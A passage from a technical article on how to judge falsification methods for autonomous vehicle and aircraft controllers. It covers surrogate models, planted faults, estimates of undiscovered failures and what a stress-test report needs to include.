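Suppose a falsifier misses a failure region in a three-variable system, even though its budget was large enough to sample the space densely. A system with more variables would give it more room to miss failures. If the miss comes from how the method works, it will probably recur there. NSGA-II, for example, would tend to cluster around known failures in any number of dimensions.

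Sorokin and colleagues also use small problems, and they reserve their distance score, CID, for developing search methods. They expect that showing that a reference set is reliable will be hard beyond about three dimensions, because one run of a large system can take minutes or hours. They suggest using mathematical test functions with an added failure condition instead. These functions may look nothing like a driving system, but a search that covers their failures badly is a poor candidate for harder problems.

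A search that does badly on a small benchmark can sometimes do better on a larger system. The disc and the strip of the invented system do not touch, but its two variables could be a slice through a system with a third variable, such as the vehicle's load. The two regions might merge at a higher load. A search that moves from each failure to nearby ones would then miss the strip in the slice but could still reach it in the full system. A method that has to learn from its simulations may also do badly on a small benchmark only because its budget there was small.

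Good recall on a small system is much weaker evidence, because failures can fill a far smaller share of the input space in a larger system. Random search covered the parking failures better than the guided methods did, but up to 3.6 per cent of all inputs failed there. The invented disc fills 3 per cent of the square. If three variables are added, and each must lie in a particular tenth of its range for the failure to occur, the failure region fills 0.003 per cent of the space. A random search with 2,000 simulations was practically certain to hit the disc but has a 6 per cent chance of hitting this smaller region. The performance of a guided search that can follow near misses may drop far less, so the ranking of the two methods can reverse.

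*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the number of parameters can affect a comparison of search methods. The team tested a partly learned motion planner in ten simulated traffic scenarios with five parameters each, then fixed some of the parameters to make smaller versions. Methods that divide the parameter space into bins did well with one or two parameters. With five, keeping the same number of bins made each bin much coarser, and these methods fell far behind the team's own method, GUARD. Testing only the smaller versions would have hidden much of that difference.

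Choosing a method's settings by its recall on one benchmark makes the problem worse, because it fits the settings to that benchmark's failure regions. A recall figure is therefore more informative if it comes from a system that developers did not use for tuning.

Tests on a small system can therefore justify rejecting a method if it had a reasonable budget, but they can't show that the method will find most failures of a large controller.

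### Predicting the failure boundary with a surrogate

A surrogate is a statistical model that is trained on a limited number of simulations and predicts the outcomes of the rest. Because it runs quickly, a tester can evaluate it on a fine grid and use the predicted failures as a reference set.

Moss and colleagues build theirs from a Gaussian process. This model predicts the value at an untested input from the tested inputs nearby, and its uncertainty grows with the distance from them. The simulator only has to report whether a run failed, and the model turns these reports into a failure probability for every input. Each round adds three simulations:

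1. One at the input where the model is least certain.
2. One near the predicted boundary, where the failure probability is about one half.
3. One drawn at random from the predicted failure region, with inputs that are common in operation more likely to come up.

The first two choices also favour inputs that are common in operation, but this preference fades as the rounds go on.

The team tested the method on three invented functions with two inputs and known failure regions. After 999 simulations, the surrogate matched the true function on 99.98, 100 and 99.84 per cent of the input space. The same model trained on random or evenly spread inputs matched it on 98.6 to 99.4 per cent.

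These figures look better than they are, because most of the space is safe. If a share u of the inputs fails and the agreement is a, then in the worst case every disagreement is a missed failure, and

recall of the map ≥ 1 − (1 − a)/u

In the third function, about 5 per cent of the inputs fail, so the map contains at least 97 per cent of the failures. With 96 per cent agreement, the same formula would guarantee only 20 per cent of them. In the team's 90-simulation experiment on two square failure regions, the method's map agreed with the truth on 96.0 per cent of the space when it sampled only near the predicted boundary, but the estimated failure probability was wrong by 94 per cent. That would happen if most runs refined the edge of the less likely square and never found the other. In the invented system, a map that leaves out the whole strip still agrees with the truth on 99.9 per cent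 of the space.

GUARD also uses a Gaussian process, but it predicts a safety measure instead of a failure probability. In the traffic scenarios this was the planner's smallest distance to another vehicle, and anything under 1 metre counted as a failure. GUARD spends its first 200 simulations where the model is least certain. The other 800 go to inputs that are uncertain, close to the 1-metre threshold, or both. It then labels an input "pass" or "fail" if the model is at least 70 per cent confident, and "unknown" otherwise. Tu and colleagues score the labels in several ways, including these:

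| Measure | GUARD | Grid of bins |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of the space labelled pass or fail | 94.3% | 87.7% |
| Error recall: share of the true failures labelled fail | 58.9% | 25.0% |
| False positive rate: share of predicted passes that really fail | 5.9% | 18.9% |

Error recall is the volume recall of the predicted failure region, and it is far lower than the coverage. Of the failures that the map labelled "pass" or "fail", 70.3 per cent were correctly labelled "fail". Combining the two figures gives a split of the unsafe volume into about 59 per cent labelled "fail", 16 per cent labelled "unknown" and 25 per cent labelled "pass", which the map presents as safe. The split is approximate because the published figures are averages over ten scenarios.

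The ground truth probably makes GUARD look better than it is. Tu and colleagues simulated each scenario on a fine grid and filled in the rest by linear interpolation, which removes any failure region that fits between the grid points. This produces a continuous surface, and a Gaussian process works best on smooth surfaces. The results also depend heavily on the kernel, the function that determines how quickly a test's influence fades with distance. Error recall ranged from 21 to 63 per cent across the kernels the team tried. Without ground truth, a tester would have trouble telling which kernel's map was accurate.

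Either surrogate could miss the invented strip if the score is flat around it, because every nearby simulation then strengthens the model's prediction that the area is safe. Only a simulation inside the strip would correct that prediction.

Searches can miss rare disturbance sequences for a similar reason. In the ten-step system, which fails after five pushes in a row, a model trained on the largest distance reached can recognise four pushes as a near miss, while a model trained only on pass and fail can't distinguish four pushes from none. Each additional step in a sequence also adds an input, and testers can't easily compensate by running more simulations because the time to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of simulations.

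### Planting known failures

The tester can also create ground truth by building faults into the system. They then run the search and count how many of those faults it finds.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, did this with a rule-based driving program. They planted 20 faults, such as a shorter sensor range, but used only the seven that were easiest to trigger. They compared random road maps with a method that simulated a map only if it added a new kind of situation. They defined 216 kinds using three distances, such as the distance from start to destination. With the same computing time, the selective method covered about 80 per cent of the kinds and the random method covered 36 per cent, but both found all seven faults.

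The result is weak evidence about either method. The experimenters counted a fault as found if its code ran and an accident occurred in the same run, whether or not the fault caused it, and about a third of runs had an accident even without a planted fault. A harmless fault active in 20 runs would therefore have had a more than 99.9 per cent chance of being counted as found. Hawkins and Alexander recognise the problem and suggest using a more mature program with harder faults. Their simulator can reproduce a run exactly from two stored random seeds, so a tester could switch the fault off, repeat each run that had an accident, and count the fault only if the accident disappears.

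Seven faults are also a very small sample, and not a random one, since the easiest faults were chosen deliberately. Even if they had been a random sample of all the faults that matter, finding all seven would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the search finds at least 65 per cent of such faults.

In a further series of tests in the study, coverage was a weak predictor of fault detection. The share of situations covered explained only 17 per cent of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

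A tester can plant a fault in a neural network controller by wrapping it in a short program that overrides its action under chosen conditions, since the network has no line of code to alter. The override could make a car drive straight ahead whenever its position and heading fall within a narrow range. If the search is over disturbance sequences, the override could act only after two strong gusts exactly three steps apart, and the tester can then calculate the probability of triggering it from the disturbance model. The tester still has to check which test inputs lead to a failure, because a controller may recover from one bad action.

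Planted faults measure recall only for failures that resemble them. A planted override with sharp edges may be harder to find than a natural failure of the same size, because it gives a guided search no slope to follow. A search could also find every planted fault and still miss a failure caused by a mechanism nobody thought of, such as the jump in ACAS Xu's bearing input.

### Estimating what remains unseen

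Statistical methods try to estimate the size of the undiscovered part from the simulations. *Part-X* estimates the volume of all failures. It keeps cutting the input space into smaller boxes until a Gaussian process can classify each one or the box reaches a minimum size. The only assumption about the robustness score is that it is locally continuous.

On two invented functions, the estimated volume of the unsafe set was within about 1 per cent of the value from random sampling. On a third, whose unsafe set has several separate pieces, it was nearly 4 per cent higher. With the stated 150,000 random evaluations, the sampling error should be about 0.6 per cent, so at least one of the two values for the third function, the estimate or the random-sampling value, was off by more than its stated uncertainty.

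The team also tested the conventional system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, varying three starting angles. Crashes are rarer when the aircraft starts higher. From 2,338.2 feet, *Part-X* found a crash in 23 of 50 runs of 5,000 simulations each, while random sampling found one in 6 of 50 runs. The advantage was larger than it looks, because the published variances fit about 150,000 simulations per random run, thirty times as many as *Part-X* used.

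The estimated volume was less reliable for such rare failures. From 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a crash, but *Part-X* estimated that about 3 in a million starts fail. If the random runs had 150,000 simulations each, they total 7.5 million without a crash, which puts the true figure below about 0.4 in a million. The estimate's interval included zero, so it was inconclusive rather than wrong, and it erred toward overstating the risk.

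For a narrow region, the error can be in the opposite direction. The smallest boxes in these experiments were 0.1 per cent of each variable's range, half the width of the invented strip, but the method only splits undecided boxes. If the score is flat around the strip, the model may classify a large box as safe before any simulation hits the strip, and boxes that look safe receive few further simulations.

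A tester can also apply the partition to another falsifier's log without running new simulations. Boxes with too few tests remain unclassified, which at least shows where the log contains no evidence.

Software testers have a simpler estimate. In fuzzing, a program receives huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and *STADS* (2018) treats this as the discovery of species. If n random tests have revealed f₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once each, the Good–Turing estimate is

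probability that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f₁/n

The reasoning is that if many kinds of behaviour have been seen only once, many others probably remain unseen. If every new bug comes with a new kind of behaviour, this figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals a bug.

The estimate works poorly when there are only a few kinds. Suppose the kinds are the failure regions of the invented system, and random search runs 500 simulations. The search has a 61 per cent chance of missing the strip. In that case no region has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero, although the true chance is 1 in 1,000. There is also a 30 per cent chance that the search hits the strip exactly once, which makes the estimate 1 in 500 when no regions are left to find. The estimate is almost exactly right when averaged over many searches, but a tester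 has only one search and would usually conclude that no region is missing.

Counting finer kinds, such as the grid cells that a run passes through, gives more data, but the cells along a controller's path depend on each other in the same way that parts of a program do. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that this dependence makes the usual estimate substantially too high for software, because a single test can reach many new parts at once.

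Guided searches also violate the assumption that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes corrected estimators for its setting, where the chance of finding a given error rises during the search. A falsifier that keeps returning to the same failures may have the opposite problem. It finds few new kinds of failure because it has stopped looking elsewhere, so the estimate of what remains can be too low.

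It is not yet clear how far testers can trust such estimates. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to check twelve estimators on artificial programs whose reachable parts are known. They also propose a check that needs no ground truth. Many estimators group tests into units, such as all the tests run in 15 minutes, and switching to 60-minute units should barely change the estimate. The same check would work for batches of controller simulations, although passing it would not prove the estimate right.

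When several searches have run on the same system, testers can pool their finds. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) uses the union of all bugs found by several fuzzers in place of the unknown total. The union is smaller than the true total, but every fuzzer is measured against it, so the comparison remains fair. That holds for counts of distinct bugs but not for distance scores such as CID. If testers had pooled the plotted parking runs of NSGA-II and random search, 83 per cent of the failures would have come from NSGA-II, and its clusters would have dominated the reference set that both methods had to cover.

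### What to require in a report of stress-test results

A reader can judge a search only if the report includes the following:

- **Input bounds.** The report should give the range of every input, the limits on disturbances, the conditions that stayed fixed and the exact failure condition.
- **Source and resolution of the ground truth.** Readers need to know whether the reference came from a grid, a reachability computation, a surrogate, planted faults or pooled finds, and how small a region it could detect. For a surrogate, that includes the kernel and the training inputs. For planted faults, it includes how the testers chose them and whether they ruled out other causes for each failure.
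- **Score and radius.** Any distance score needs its radius and the scaling of the inputs, and region recall needs the rule for connecting failures. Testers should say whether they fixed these before seeing the results.
- **Budget.** The count should include simulations for training, tuning and starting the search, along with the number of repeated runs and the spread between them.
- **Random baseline.** Random search should have the same budget and bounds. If it finds no failure in n independent simulations, the report can still state that the failure probability under that sampling is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.
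- **Regions missed.** On a small system, this is a list of every failure region without a discovered failure, with its location, size and probability. On a large one, testers can list the planted faults that the search did not find, the boxes that remained undecided and any failures known from earlier tests or from operation that the search did not reproduce.
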